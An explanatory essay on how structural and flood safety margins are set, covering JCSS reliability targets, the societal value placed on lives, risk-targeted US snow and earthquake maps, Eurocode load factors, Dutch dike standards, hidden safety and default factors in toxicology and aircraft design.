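The Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS) classes the consequences of failure by the ratio of total cost (construction plus failure) to construction cost. The ratio is below 2 for minor consequences (silos and masts), 2 to 5 for moderate ones (offices and flats) and 5 to 10 for large ones (hospitals and main bridges). If the ratio is above 10 and the failure cost is also large in absolute terms, the JCSS recommends a full cost-benefit analysis, which might show that the structure should not be built.

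In the middle of the table, the cost of safety matters more than the consequences. Moving from moderate to large consequences halves the acceptable failure probability, while moving from normal to large costs raises it 50-fold. By the same reasoning, JCSS recommends lower reliability targets for existing structures, which are expensive to strengthen, and for structures that will stand for less than ten years, which have less time to repay the investment.

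JCSS also assigns lower reliability targets where a load or strength has a V above 0.4, as earthquake loads often do, because reaching a high one would be prohibitively expensive. Where V is below 0.1, it recommends a higher target because the extra safety costs very little. This is the effect of s in the formula for p*.

ASCE 7-22 has such a gap between earthquakes and other loads. For ordinary buildings (Risk Category II), its target for other loads is a β of 3.0 over 50 years, which STRUCTURE magazine's *What Has Changed and Why?* converts to 3 failures per 100,000 buildings a year. Its target for earthquakes is a 1 percent probability of collapse in 50 years, or about 20 per 100,000 a year, so the stated risk from earthquakes is almost seven times as high.

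The real gap is probably wider, because the two figures count different events. The target for other loads covers the failure of any single member, which may only mean that a beam begins to yield, while the earthquake target covers collapse. A building can lose a member without collapsing, so its yearly probability of collapse under snow or wind should be below 3 in 100,000.

There is little sign that cost was the reason for this gap, though it could explain one this large, since one step in the JCSS table is worth a factor of 50. Amoroso and colleagues confirm that the targets for other loads are still based on past practice. Vrouwenvelder, in *Target reliabilities in codes of practice*, likewise notes that most codes don't explicitly count the cost of safety, but that it may implicitly influence them when they treat accidental loads differently from normal ones. Nobody seems to have chosen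 the lower target for earthquakes by optimising, although it is roughly what an optimisation would recommend.

### Why higher classes also bring more checking

A larger margin does little to prevent failures caused by gross errors, such as a misread drawing. Suppose these errors cause failure with a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000, and extra steel barely changes this figure. The optimal margin stays the same, because it depends on how quickly the failure probability p falls as the margin grows, not on the level of p. Köhler finds this reassuring, because the calculation remains valid even if it leaves out gross errors.

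It is less reassuring for safety, because in this example reducing the calculated probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million would lower the total risk by only about 8 percent. The expected loss from errors rises in proportion to the stakes, and checking can reduce it but thicker members can't. Higher consequence classes therefore usually require more checking of the design and more inspection during construction, as well as a larger factor.

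Annex B of EN 1990:2023 covers design quality, design checking, the quality of the building work and site inspection. The annex is only guidance, and its force depends on each country's law. JCSS makes its reliability targets conditional on such measures, so a building that meets the β for its class but hasn't been checked doesn't have the reliability its class implies.

How a structure fails also matters. JCSS recommends a higher target for a member that would break without warning than for one that would sag first and give people time to leave. Extra ductility, the capacity to bend a long way before breaking, can therefore lower the stakes without making failure less likely.

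### Pricing lives

To use the formula for a structure that people occupy, somebody has to assign deaths a monetary value that can be compared with the cost of construction. Van Dantzig was uneasy about this. He looked at what the state already paid to save lives, for example by guarding railway crossings, and found that the amounts varied too widely to provide a norm. The state spent very large sums on dangers that caught the public imagination and refused to spend small sums that would have saved many people.

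He then tried doubling the material loss to account for the dead. He thought this implied about 100,000 guilders per life, far more than he considered acceptable as a general norm, although his own totals for 1953 give a figure closer to a million. Doubling H raises the dike by only s·ln 2, or about 23 centimetres. Any value per life he considered acceptable would have added so little height that he called the result technically impossible and emotionally unacceptable. He finally recommended multiplying the loss by a more or less arbitrary factor that the responsible authorities, not scientists, would choose.

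The modern reply is to estimate how much a society is willing, or able, to pay for a small reduction in many people's risk that would prevent one death on average. Engineers call this the societal willingness to pay, and derive it from national income and life expectancy using the Life Quality Index. Köhler lists values from ISO 2394, in US dollars adjusted for purchasing power and with a 3 percent interest rate: about 2.8 million for the United States, 3.5 million for Norway, 712,000 for Brazil and 48,000 for Mali. He stresses that these figures are not the value of anyone's life.

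The figure sets a minimum level of safety. Designers must keep adding margin as long as it saves lives for less than society's willingness to pay, even if the owner's own calculation would have stopped earlier. In the notation used here, with p as a yearly probability, the condition is

−p′(m) ≤ c·r/(W·N)

where W is the willingness to pay, N is the expected number of deaths in a failure, and r is the yearly interest rate plus the rate at which structures become obsolete. The cost-optimal margin is acceptable only if it also meets this condition.

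This answers the complaint that engineers put a price on identifiable people, but it does less to address unfairness. The same formula allows a weaker building in Mali than in the United States, because the willingness to pay is about 59 times lower. Supporters can reply that a poor country which spent American sums on its buildings would have less left for clinics and clean water, which might save more lives. That is a reasonable argument about how a nation should spend its money, but it doesn't help someone who has to live in the weaker building while others benefit from the savings. A limit on individual risk addresses that problem more directly. Vrouwenvelder notes that various countries have such limits, and that they are sometimes stricter than rules based on the total number of deaths.

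### Counting how bad a failure is

The formulas so far use a single loss H for every failure. Van Dantzig assumed that any water above the dike would destroy everything behind it, and β likewise does not distinguish a slight failure from a total one.

Leblouba, Barakat and Awad (2025), in *A Severity-Aware Reliability Index for Risk-Informed Structural Design*, propose a second index to make up for this. They calculate the average shortfall of strength among the cases that fail and divide it by the standard deviation of g, the difference between strength and load. They then find the β at which a normally distributed g would have the same average shortfall, and call this β the severity-aware index. If g is normal, the two indices agree.

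The reliability index β and the severity-aware index can differ greatly when extreme loads are possible. In one simulated structural member, the live load came from a much higher range once in 2,000 cases. The member failed about 9 times in 100,000, which gives a β of 3.74 and looks very safe. But its failures were about twice as severe as a normal distribution would predict, and the severity-aware index was only 1.28. In another simulation, a small share of the loads had so heavy a tail that their variance was infinite, which left the severity-aware index undefined. Leblouba and colleagues recommend treating an undefined index as a warning.

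A weakness of the index is that it depends on how deep failures are and hardly reflects how often they happen. In its inventors' own examples, one simulated system failed about 3 times in 1,000 and another about 64 times in 1,000, yet their severity-aware indices were 2.67 and 2.72 respectively, so the system that failed over 20 times as often scored slightly better. An engineer would therefore have to read the new index alongside β, as its inventors intend.

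The index also measures severity by how much strength is missing, not by how much harm a failure would cause. A roof whose strength falls short by 5 percent may kill nobody if the hall is empty and hundreds if it is full. The index would be the same in both cases, so a designer would still need a consequence class or an estimate of H to distinguish them.

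## What happened when uniform margins were replaced by local ones?

Local margins require data from each place, and for a long time code writers had too little. Longer records and faster computers have since allowed engineers to recalculate US snow loads, US earthquake maps and Dutch flood standards place by place, and to estimate the effect of more specific load factors in the Eurocodes. The gains are calculated rather than observed, because the failures are too rare to count over a few decades.

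### US snow loads

Before its 2022 edition, the American load standard ASCE 7 applied the same factor of 1.6 everywhere to the local ground snow load, defined as the load exceeded at a site once in 50 years on average. The factor came from a 1980 calibration by the National Bureau of Standards, which averaged the snow statistics of eight sites, including Boston, Omaha and Great Falls, Montana. Most of the eight records covered 25 or 26 winters, and none was longer.

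A single factor works only if the worst winters exceed ordinary ones by a similar proportion everywhere, and they don't. *The 2020 National Snow Load Study*, by Bean, Maguire and colleagues, contrasts Duluth, Minnesota, with Baltimore. In Duluth the yearly peak builds up over many storms, so extreme years are not far above typical ones. In Baltimore it comes from a few large storms, and one more large storm can raise it by a large proportion. The distribution of yearly peaks therefore has a heavy tail in Baltimore and a light one in Duluth. Colorado has both kinds of climate, and *Reliability-based design snow loads*, by Liel, DeBock and colleagues (2017), found that the load needed there for a β of 3.0 could be larger or smaller than the 50-year load, depending on the site. The old method was conservative in the mountains and unsafe on the eastern plains.

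For the national study, Bean's team reduced 236 million daily measurements from more than 65,000 locations to nearly 8,000 usable stations. They fitted a distribution to the yearly maximum loads at each station, with a shape parameter that determines how heavy the tail is. They then simulated a typical structure, a steel beam under the flat roof of a heated building.

The simulation starts with a trial snow load and gives the beam exactly the strength the code would require for that load. It then draws a million 50-year snow maxima, each with its own steel strength, roof weight and ratio of roof snow to ground snow. An ordinary building, with its target β of 3.0, may fail in at most 1,349 of the million cases. If it fails more often, the simulation raises the trial load and starts again. The final load already contains the margin for snow, so designers multiply it by 1.0.

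In Baltimore the factored ground snow load rose from 40 pounds per square foot (25 times 1.6) to 60. *Ground Snow Loads for ASCE 7-22* (Maguire, Bean and colleagues) puts the increase in the total design load on a light roof there at 30 percent. The change was far smaller in most places, where the factored roof load is between 0.95 and 1.15 times the old one. The average increase is about 5 percent. Even in Baltimore, the total cost of two metal buildings rose by less than 1 percent.

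Some local officials had already corrected the national figure. Baltimore County required a factored roof snow load of at least 48 pounds per square foot, more than the 42 that follows from the new map. Portland and Denver had also replaced the national loads with requirements similar to the new ones.

### Why no single multiplier for stakes fits every climate

The old standard also multiplied the snow load by 1.2 for the highest-stakes buildings (Risk Category IV), such as hospitals and fire stations. The new one has a separate map for each risk category, and the ratio between the maps' loads varies with the climate.

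The extra load that a higher risk category requires depends on the local spread s, because the formula for the cost-optimal margin multiplies s by the logarithm of the stakes. Category IV allows 232 failures per million instead of 1,349, or 5.8 times fewer. Under an exponential tail, dividing the failure probability by 5.8 always takes an extra load of s·ln 5.8, or about 1.8s. This is 3.5 pounds per square foot where s is 2, and nearly 9 where s is 5. The percentage increase also depends on the original load.

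The shape of the tail matters even more. The table extends three example distributions from the snow study to the failure rates of the two categories. Loads are in multiples of each distribution's scale, which is s for the exponential tail.

| Tail | 50-year load | Load exceeded once in 37,000 years (Category II) | Load exceeded once in 215,000 years (Category IV) | Increase from II to IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
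| Light | 2.7 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 4% |
| Exponential | 3.9 | 10.5 | 12.3 | 17% |
| Heavy | 5.9 | 36 | 53 | 48% |

A multiplier of 1.2 is far too large for the light tail and far too small for the heavy one. The old factor of 1.6 doesn't suit both tails either. It raises the light tail's 50-year load to 4.3, almost exactly its Category II load, but raises the heavy tail's to only 9.5, when its Category II load is 36. Real sites probably differ in the same direction but by less than the table shows, because the steel supplies part of the margin and a roof usually holds less snow than the ground.

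### US earthquake maps

The earthquake maps in US codes from 2000 onwards aimed at a uniform hazard. Over most of the country, they gave the strength of shaking that had a 2 percent chance of being exceeded at each site in 50 years, or about once in 2,500 years. The maps would also give every building the same probability of collapse if each one collapsed when shaking reached the mapped strength and never below it, but engineers don't know precisely how much shaking a building can withstand.

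Suppose that two towns both experience shaking above 1g (the acceleration of gravity) once in 2,500 years. In the first town, shaking above 0.5g comes once in 250 years and shaking above 2g once in 25,000. In the second, the figures are once in 800 and once in 8,000. Now let a building have a 10 percent chance of being able to withstand only 0.5g and a 90 percent chance of being able to withstand 2g. Its yearly probability of collapse in the first town is

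0.1 × 1/250 + 0.9 × 1/25,000 ≈ 4.4 in 10,000

and in the second

0.1 × 1/800 + 0.9 × 1/8,000 ≈ 2.4 in 10,000

The first town has almost twice the risk, although both have the same mapped shaking. Most of its risk comes from the chance that the building is weak, because moderate shaking is so common there.

Luco, Ellingwood and colleagues (2007), in *Risk-Targeted versus Current Seismic Design Maps for the Conterminous United States*, made this calculation with a continuous range of strengths:

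P(collapse) = ∫ P(shaking > c) · f(c) dc

Here c is a possible strength of the building and f(c) is the probability density of that strength. The first term comes from the site's hazard curve, which gives the yearly probability of exceeding each level of shaking. The risk integral adds up the risk over every possible strength. The calculation uses a lognormal distribution for f(c), with a standard deviation of 0.8 on the logarithmic scale, placed so that a building has a 10 percent chance of collapsing at the mapped shaking.

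A site near San Francisco and one near Memphis had similar mapped values, 1.38g and 1.29g, but the probability of collapse in 50 years was 1.1 percent at the San Francisco site and 0.7 percent at the Memphis site. Across the country, the probabilities differed by almost a factor of four. To give both sites a 1 percent probability of collapse, the design value had to rise by 4 percent to 1.44g near San Francisco and fall by 19 percent to 1.04g near Memphis.

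The International Building Code adopted risk-targeted seismic maps in 2012. *New "Risk-Targeted" Seismic Maps Introduced into Building Codes* (2012), from the US government's earthquake programme, NEHRP, reports that design values for buildings of about two storeys fell by about 20 percent in Memphis, Paducah and Charleston and rose by about as much around Sacramento. New earthquake data accounted for part of these changes.

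Before the recalculation, some cities in the Southeast had refused to adopt the maps, which required them to design for shaking comparable to California's although they believed their risk was much lower. The Building Seismic Safety Council's *BSSC Project 17 Final Report* (2019) describes this dispute. The council, which drafts the earthquake provisions that US codes rely on, adopted the new basis partly to answer such complaints.

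Risk is still not uniform near the most active faults. If a fault produces a large earthquake every 250 years, only one in ten of those earthquakes will cause shaking above the 2,500-year level. Engineers considered it unreasonable to design for shaking that strong, so the maps cap the design values at a level that about one in six of the fault's large earthquakes would exceed. Under the 2014 maps, the calculated probability of collapse beside some California faults reaches 9.45 percent in 50 years, over nine times the target.

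Some members of the council's committee proposed setting an explicit, higher target for risk near faults instead. The committee refused, preferring to leave the risk there "an essentially uncontrolled outcome" of its choice of earthquakes.

### Load factors in the Eurocodes

A margin can also be local to a type of load. The Eurocodes multiply permanent loads by 1.35 and all variable loads by 1.5, whether from wind, snow or the people and furniture in a building. *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes* (Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen, 2023) tested these factors on 810 design equations, covering nine combinations of material and type of failure under many mixtures of loads.

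With the most demanding of the code's three formulas for combining loads, β over 50 years averaged 3.74, close to the target of 3.8. But individual values ranged from 2.4 to 4.5, or from about 8 failures in 1,000 to 3 in a million. The probability of failure therefore varied more than 2,000-fold among designs that all satisfy the same code.

The three engineers then calibrated a separate factor for each type of load: 1.19 for permanent loads, 1.94 for wind, 2.35 for snow and 1.60 for people and furniture. With these factors, the standard deviation of β fell from 0.46 to 0.24. Most of the remaining variation was between materials, whose factors they had left unchanged. A designer would have at most three more numbers to remember, but the factored load on a roof that carries mainly snow would rise by more than half. A roof that carries mainly its own weight would need a little less strength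 than now.

Köhler and colleagues call the calibration preliminary. They also note that countries have used all three formulas for roughly 20 years, and that nobody has reported more failures where the less demanding ones apply. This is less reassuring than it sounds. The average β falls from 3.74 to 3.48 under the least demanding formula, which corresponds to roughly 16 more failures per 100,000 structures over 50 years, or about one more a year among 300,000 structures. An increase that small would be hard to notice among failures caused by mistakes in design and construction.

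The higher factors for snow and wind may not all be necessary. Formichi and colleagues found that several European countries' snow and wind maps already give higher loads than the data support. Existing factors meet the recommended targets once this hidden margin is counted, so code writers who ignore it will raise the factors unnecessarily and waste material. Engineers therefore need to know what other margins were already in place before they replace a uniform factor with local ones.

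### Dutch flood standards

Dutch law divided the country's main flood-prone land into 53 large dike rings, areas enclosed by connected dikes, dunes or high ground. Their standards already differed, but only the once-in-10,000-years standard for central Holland, where van Dantzig had done his calculation, came from weighing costs against benefits. A commission scaled the other coastal standards from it by comparing potential damage, and ignored the cost of the dikes. Most river areas had a standard of once in 1,250 years, which came from a committee that considered nothing stricter because earlier dike works had damaged the landscape.

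In 2008 a new Delta Committee recommended making every standard at least ten times stricter because population and wealth had grown. Kind's *Economically efficient flood protection standards for the Netherlands* instead calculated an optimal standard for each dike ring or part of one. The optimal return period was close to 38 times the ratio of flood damage to the cost of making floods ten times rarer.

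The simple formula for the optimal failure probability gives nearly the same rule. In its notation, reducing that probability tenfold costs c·s·ln 10, and H is the damage from one flood divided by the interest rate. At the 5.5 percent rate the Dutch government prescribed, the optimal return period is 42 times the same ratio of flood damage to the cost of a tenfold reduction. The agreement may be partly luck, because the simple formula ignores economic growth and the fixed costs of dike works.

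Some areas where a flood would do less damage needed stricter standards because reducing the risk there cost much less. A flood in the Betuwe, a large river area, would cause about 71 billion euros of damage in 2050, against 6.6 billion in the area around the town of Zutphen. But a tenfold reduction in risk costs 850 million euros in the Betuwe and 35 million in Zutphen, so the optimal standard is once in 2,700 years for the Betuwe and once in 8,700 years for Zutphen. Both had a legal standard of once in 1,250 years. On the island of Terschelling, the legal standard of once in 2,000 years was stricter than the optimal one of once in 300 years.

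Kind's estimates are rough. The 80 percent confidence interval for a typical ring spans a factor of five, so an estimated optimum of once in 2,000 years could be anywhere from once in 1,000 to once in 5,000. The required height grows with the logarithm of the return period, so this range corresponds to about 70 percent of the extra height needed for a tenfold reduction in flood probability. The general pattern was more robust than the individual numbers. Standards along the Rhine and Meuse seemed too low and many on the coast too high, and the estimates did not support a tenfold increase in protection everywhere.

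*Economically Efficient Standards to Protect the Netherlands Against Flooding* (Eijgenraam, Kind and colleagues, 2014) puts the cost of the uniform tenfold increase at 11.5 billion euros. Raising the standards in only three critical regions would cost about 7.8 billion less and still bring two-thirds of the benefits. The 7.8 billion is the projected difference between the two plans, not a measured saving. The responsible state secretary accepted the results in 2012 as a basis for legislation, and new standards became law in 2017.

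The study also had to deal with old legal standards that specified how rarely water should exceed a certain level, though many people took them for the probability of a flood. Actual flood probabilities were on average two to five times higher, partly because water can seep under a dike and wash out the soil before the water level reaches the top. A precise local margin against high water did little to prevent such failures.

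Kind considered only stronger dikes and left out measures that would reduce the damage from a flood. The Netherlands had little experience with such measures. *Fundamentals of Flood Protection*, published by the Dutch expertise network on flood protection (ENW), notes that the 2014 Delta Programme also put prevention ahead of spatial planning and crisis management. Where measures like these reduce the potential damage, the optimal dike would be lower.

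### Short records and long extrapolations

A smaller area usually means fewer observations. The snow study's target was one failure in 37,000 years, but snow records cover well under 150 years, many of them less than 50. As with van Dantzig's dikes, the result depends on a part of the distribution's tail that nobody has observed. Bean and colleagues report that Bennett, re-examining the old factor of 1.6 in 1988, thought a β of 3.0 might require a factor as high as 4.6 under a different model of snow on roofs.

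To stabilise the estimates, the team smoothed the shape parameter across each region, so that similar stations near each other have similar tails. They also chose a mapping method that does not have to reproduce the value at every station, which keeps one bad record from distorting the map. The published map has a half-mile grid, but each value on it depends heavily on the values around it. Maguire and Bean (2022), in *Reliability-Targeted Design Ground Snow Loads in ASCE 7-22*, acknowledge that this makes microclimates hard to detect where stations are sparse.

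Some places have no nearby stations that are useful for estimating their loads. In an earlier map of Utah, estimates became unreasonably high at elevations far above the nearest stations. Utah State University explains that the map therefore gives no load above 429 pounds per square foot, the highest 50-year load at any station. The national map still leaves some high mountain peaks to individual studies.

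Bean's team decided against giving poorly measured places a larger margin. With one, a station that measures only snow depth would get a higher design load than one that weighs the snow, even if the same amount fell at both, and nobody could tell whether a high value came from the climate or from a lack of data. Their choice keeps the map easier to interpret, but a β of 3.0 is less certain at a station with 30 winters of data than at one with 100, and the design load doesn't account for the difference.

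### Typical buildings on unusual sites

Even local margins depend on assumptions that are the same everywhere. The snow maps give a uniform β for the steel beam in the simulation, but a heavier roof or another material may have a different β. Luco's earthquake calculation assumes that every building has the same distribution of strength relative to the mapped shaking. Luco and colleagues found that changing the spread from 0.8 to 0.6 or 1.0 made little difference overall. The results depended more on the assumption that 10 percent of buildings would collapse at the mapped shaking.

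Tall buildings take longer than low ones to sway back and forth once, so engineers need to know how strongly an earthquake will shake buildings with different sway periods. US codes derived this from a few local values and a standard curve. One such assumption was that the curve fit all soils, but around 2015 engineers discovered that it did not fit soft soils in large earthquakes. On very soft soil, the strongest response can come at sway periods well above one second, where the standard curve is already falling.

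As a stopgap, the provisions required special studies for many slow-swaying buildings on soft soil. The Building Seismic Safety Council then recommended replacing the standard curve with separate values for each soil type at many sway periods, and adding three intermediate soil types. This corrected a local margin that was wrong at unusual sites by making it more local still, which meant estimating many more numbers.

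### Design values that change with each edition

Before 1997, US codes divided the country into a few broad earthquake zones, whose boundaries rarely moved. The zones were crude, but builders in each one learned what the code required and how to do it. The later maps changed whenever scientists revised their models. Most changes were below 20 percent, though some reversed changes made in the previous edition.

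The 2009 provisions used new equations for predicting ground shaking, which lowered some design values in the West by a surprising amount. In response, the committee redefined design shaking as the shaking in the strongest horizontal direction, which brought the values back to about their earlier level. In a later edition, newer equations raised some of the values again. Because the new definition was still in force, design values in those areas ended up substantially higher, although the ground was no more dangerous than before.

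Small changes can have large effects because the provisions also use the mapped values to assign each building to a seismic design category, which determines which structural systems are allowed and how their details must be built. Near a boundary, modest revisions to the values can move a building into a stricter category in one edition and back in the next, and engineers and contractors have to relearn the rules each time. Some jurisdictions skipped editions that would have made their requirements stricter, expecting the next one to relax them again, so they also missed unrelated safety improvements. The affected areas include Memphis, St. Louis and Charleston, which all face a real earthquake hazard.

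The council's committee considered averaging each new map with the previous ones. Temporary swings would partly cancel out, while a lasting change, such as the discovery of a new fault, would take full effect over several editions. Most members thought the idea was valid, but some objected to using models that had been refuted by new data. The committee dropped the idea for that edition because the maps were switching to values at many sway periods, which made averaging impractical.

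It recommended separating the categories from the design values instead. The design values would keep following the latest science, but a separate map would assign the categories. A committee could leave a boundary on that map in place if the proposed shift was within the uncertainty of the models. Because the map would assume a default soil everywhere, some buildings on firm ground would have to meet stricter rules than their site requires, and some on the softest soils could fall into a lower category than before.

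## Why do engineers keep uniform factors where they could calculate local ones?

Snow and earthquake codes could become local because engineers had long records of both hazards. But structures also fail because of mistakes, or because nobody understood how they would break, and no one can map those dangers. Engineers keep general safety factors partly to protect against them. Simple rules are also easier to follow, and a factor that has worked for decades may cover things that a new calculation leaves out.

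### Dangers without a probability

Probabilistic analysis is replacing safety factors in more and more fields. In *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, Doorn and Hansson (2011) argue that engineers need both. Calculated probabilities help engineers decide which dangers to tackle first and compare safety measures, but in most applications there is too much uncertainty to treat the result as an objective probability of failure. Safety factors also protect against dangers whose probability nobody can meaningfully estimate.

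Hansson illustrates this with an imaginary ship. Its builder has a convincing plan to make it unsinkable, and a risk analysis finds that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars per life saved. Hansson thinks a good engineer should fit them anyway, because the analysis may be wrong, in which case leaving them out would be disastrous. The Titanic had lifeboats for only about half the people on board because its watertight compartments supposedly made it unsinkable.

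Of the five kinds of trouble that safety factors are meant to cover, engineers can calculate some much better than others.

| Source of failure | What engineers can calculate | When a larger factor helps |
|---|---|---|
| Higher loads than foreseen | The probability, if records are long enough | Always, but less under a heavy tail |
| Weaker material than foreseen | The probability, if there are enough tests | Always |
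| Imperfect theory of the failure | The typical error of a formula, from tests | If the theory is only moderately wrong |
| Unknown way of failing | Nothing | If the extra material happens to resist it |
| Human error | At best, how often common mistakes occur | If the mistake is small |

Hansson considers the last three hard to treat with probabilities, but this is too pessimistic about imperfect theories. Thoft-Christensen (2007) explains in *Papers* that engineers can divide a member's actual strength by the strength their formula predicted, and treat the ratio as another random variable. They can do this only for formulas that someone has tested on similar members.

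Doorn and Hansson give a good reason to keep a reserve, but not to make it the same everywhere. A new material probably has more undiscovered ways of failing than a familiar one, so it should arguably have a larger reserve. Nobody knows how much larger, and engineers often use a uniform factor because they have no data for varying it.

Simplicity is a separate reason. Thoft-Christensen notes that newer structural codes are more complex, which makes designs more expensive and misinterpretation more likely. A code with fewer factors can achieve the same average safety if builders use somewhat more material. (Bank regulators have had a similar dispute about simple and complex rules.)

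### What makes structures fail

Thoft-Christensen attributes the vast majority of structural failures to gross errors, which are fundamental mistakes in planning, design, construction, use or maintenance that could cause a failure. Examples include an overlooked load, the wrong grade of steel, and heavy equipment on an office floor. He cites a study of 120 building failures in which more than 60 percent were due to inexperienced staff. In about half of all cases, the main cause was that somebody had not understood the relevant design concepts, such as the tendency of a slender beam to twist sideways under load. Engineers often cite a survey of about 800 cases, Matousek and Schneider's *Untersuchungen zur Struktur des Sicherheitsproblems von Bauwerken* (1976), for the view that human error causes most failures.

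Such figures need some caution. Thoft-Christensen's definition is broad enough to include mistakes that the whole profession would have made. Investigators also search collapsed buildings for mistakes far more thoroughly than anyone searches standing ones, so it is hard to know how many sound buildings contain the same mistakes. And an error may cause a collapse only when combined with an unusual load, in which case both are causes.

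Even so, arithmetic makes the claim plausible. In one of Thoft-Christensen's examples, a structure has an average strength of 380 newtons per square millimetre, an average load effect of 230, and a failure probability of 0.0013. If the builder uses a lower grade of steel by mistake, the average strength falls to 280 and the failure probability rises to 0.16. If one structure in 100 were built with this mistake, those structures would account for about 55 percent of all failures.

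The share of failures due to the wrong grade also depends on the margin. With 10 percent more steel in every structure, total failures would fall by almost three quarters, but this share would rise to about 85 percent. If gross errors dominate the failure statistics, that may be partly because the margins are preventing failures from ordinary variation.

### More steel or more checking?

How much a larger factor helps depends on the size of the error. The table extends the same example to a much worse mistake. Thoft-Christensen's list of typical errors includes using 20-millimetre reinforcing bars instead of 40-millimetre ones, which have four times the cross-section. The last column assumes that such a mistake leaves the structure with a quarter of its strength.

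| Failures per 1,000 structures | No error | Lower grade of steel | A quarter of the strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 1.3 | 157 | 999 |
| 10 percent more steel | 0.12 | 63 | 998 |

The extra steel reduces failures 11-fold in correct structures and 2.5-fold in those with the lower grade, but hardly reduces them after the worst mistake. It may also do nothing if the designer overlooked how the structure would fail. For example, a stronger grade of steel is hardly any stiffer, so it does little to stop a slender beam from buckling sideways.

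Checking can catch a mistake of any size, and large ones should be easier to notice. Thoft-Christensen compares the costs of checking with those of added strength, assuming that a failure costs 20 times as much as the structure. If quality control keeps gross errors below 2 percent of structures, the optimal strength hardly changes, however serious the errors are. At 5 percent, moderate errors justify a noticeably stronger structure, but a designer who ignores them raises the expected total cost by at most 15 percent. He concludes that code writers can generally set their factors without considering gross errors, and should spend relatively more on inspection and checking.

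The result depends on the assumed costs, and ignoring moderate errors could be much more expensive if a failure cost thousands of times as much as the structure. Checkers also can't recognise a danger that the whole profession has missed. Thoft-Christensen's examples are metal fatigue, brittle fracture and the decay of concrete made with high-alumina cement, all once unknown to engineers. A general reserve protects against such dangers only by luck, but it may be the only protection available.

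### Hidden safety

Some of the reserve in a structure comes from the code's simplified models of loads and materials rather than from safety factors. Code writers usually choose simplifications that err on the safe side, and engineers call the resulting reserve hidden safety. *On the edge of structural code development* (Teichgräber, 2024) defines it by comparing two failure probabilities for the same design, one from the code's models and one from models that include only natural variation.

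Hidden safety causes no trouble while everyone uses the standard models, but it becomes a problem when an engineer switches to a more exact model and keeps the old factors. The exact model removes the bias towards safety, which makes failure more likely, but it also reduces the uncertainty, which makes failure less likely. The larger effect determines whether the structure is more or less safe.

Teichgräber tested this on the wind loads in the Eurocodes. The code multiplies four main numbers, which describe the local wind, the terrain and height, the shape of the building and its response to gusts. In his analysis, the true values average 80, 80, 90 and 100 percent of the code's values. He then replaced the code's values with estimates like those engineers get from site wind records and wind tunnel tests.

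| Replaced value | Required strength, relative to the code | Failure probability, relative to the code |
|---|---|---|
| Local wind | 0.80 | 1.08 |
| Terrain and height | 0.84 | 3.05 |
| Shape | 0.92 | 1.50 |
| Response to gusts | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| All four | 0.62 | 4.22 |

Better data on the local wind reduced the required strength by a fifth with almost no loss of safety, because the added certainty nearly made up for losing the code's conservative bias. The code had no such bias in the response to gusts, so a better estimate simply made the buildings safer. Replacing all four values more than quadrupled the failure probability. An extra factor of 1.20 on the wind load restored the original level of safety, and the buildings still needed only 70 percent of the strength that the code required. Most of the reduction in strength was therefore safe, but an engineer who kept the old factors would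 have reduced the strength too far.

Records from 265 German weather stations support the estimate for the local wind, but Teichgräber found no data to check the estimate for terrain and height, which has the largest effect on safety.

He also compared the Eurocodes' standard traffic load with a simulation based on measured traffic at three places on German motorways. Across 27 designs for concrete bridges, designing for the simulated traffic took 29 percent less steel and raised the calculated failure probability by almost seven orders of magnitude. The standard bridges had an extremely low failure probability, so this increase doesn't prove that the lighter ones are dangerous. But the lighter bridges would have less spare strength if lorries became heavier.

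The same problem arises with old structures. When a bridge fails the standard check, engineers often reassess it with a more exact model and find that it passes. Unless they also adjust the safety factors, they may be approving the bridge only because the new model leaves out the extra margin hidden in the standard one.

### Toxicology's factor of 100

Toxicologists face a similar choice between a default factor and one based on data. Clausen, Hansson and Nilsson (2006), in *Generalizing the safety factor approach*, found no sign that toxicologists and engineers had ever discussed their common problems. One of these is how to distinguish natural variability from lack of knowledge. Toxicologists' customary factor of 100 covers both. Some people will always be more sensitive than others, but research can reduce the uncertainty about how humans differ from rats.

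Clausen and Cantwell give a formula that separates the sources of uncertainty:

acceptable dose = harmless animal dose / (U_A · U_H · U_S · U_D · M)

U_A covers the difference between species, and U_H covers sensitive people. U_S applies when the animal study was short, U_D applies when studies are missing, and M covers anything else experts consider relevant. U_A and U_H are each 10, which gives the customary factor of 100, and the others equal 1 if there is nothing to correct.

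Suppose that 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day did rats no harm in a long and complete study. The default factor of 100 gives an acceptable human dose of 0.5 milligrams per kilogram a day. If research showed that humans were only twice as sensitive as rats, U_A would fall to 2 and the acceptable dose would rise to 2.5 milligrams, so the default would have been needlessly strict. If humans turned out to be 20 times as sensitive, the acceptable dose would fall to 0.25 milligrams, and the default would have been too lenient.

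Toxicologists still need the default because the best data would come from experiments they can't ethically perform on people, and regulators often can't wait for other evidence. Clausen and Cantwell think safety factors are common partly because people are unable or unwilling to postpone a judgement.

### The aircraft factor of 1.5

Aircraft designers have used a factor of 1.5 since the 1930s. The structure of a large airliner must withstand 1.5 times the limit load, which is the highest load designers expect in service, for at least three seconds. Accounts of the factor's origin differ, but a common one is that the aluminium alloys of the time broke at roughly 1.5 times the stress at which they began to bend permanently. An aircraft that could just carry the limit load without bending permanently would then break at about 1.5 times that load, so the factor required little extra weight.

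The safety factor has stayed the same partly because designers account for local differences elsewhere. They calculate the limit load for each type of aircraft from the manoeuvres and gusts it may meet, and they derive the strength of each material from tests. If the failure of a single part could bring down the structure, they must normally assume a strength that 99 percent of the material exceeds, with 95 percent confidence. If other parts could take over the load, they can use a strength that 90 percent exceeds, with the same confidence. The assumed strength is therefore lower for materials that vary more or have been tested less. Castings and some joints need additional factors.

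Manufacturers also test whole airframes. In 2006 an Airbus A380 wing broke in a test at about 1.45 times the limit load, slightly below the requirement, and Airbus strengthened the wing. Inspectors look for cracks throughout an aircraft's life, and a cracked structure must be able to carry substantial loads until they find the cracks.

The good safety record of airliner structures comes from the whole system, so nobody can tell how much of it is due to using a factor of 1.5 instead of, say, 1.4. Lowering the factor to find out would be risky. Lack of data has also slowed the move to calculated factors. Hansson quotes Zhu, who wrote in 1993 that reliability-based design for composite aircraft was much more reasonable in theory, but expected safety factors to dominate for some time because there were too few statistics on materials and loads.

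### Does a uniform factor only conceal probabilities?

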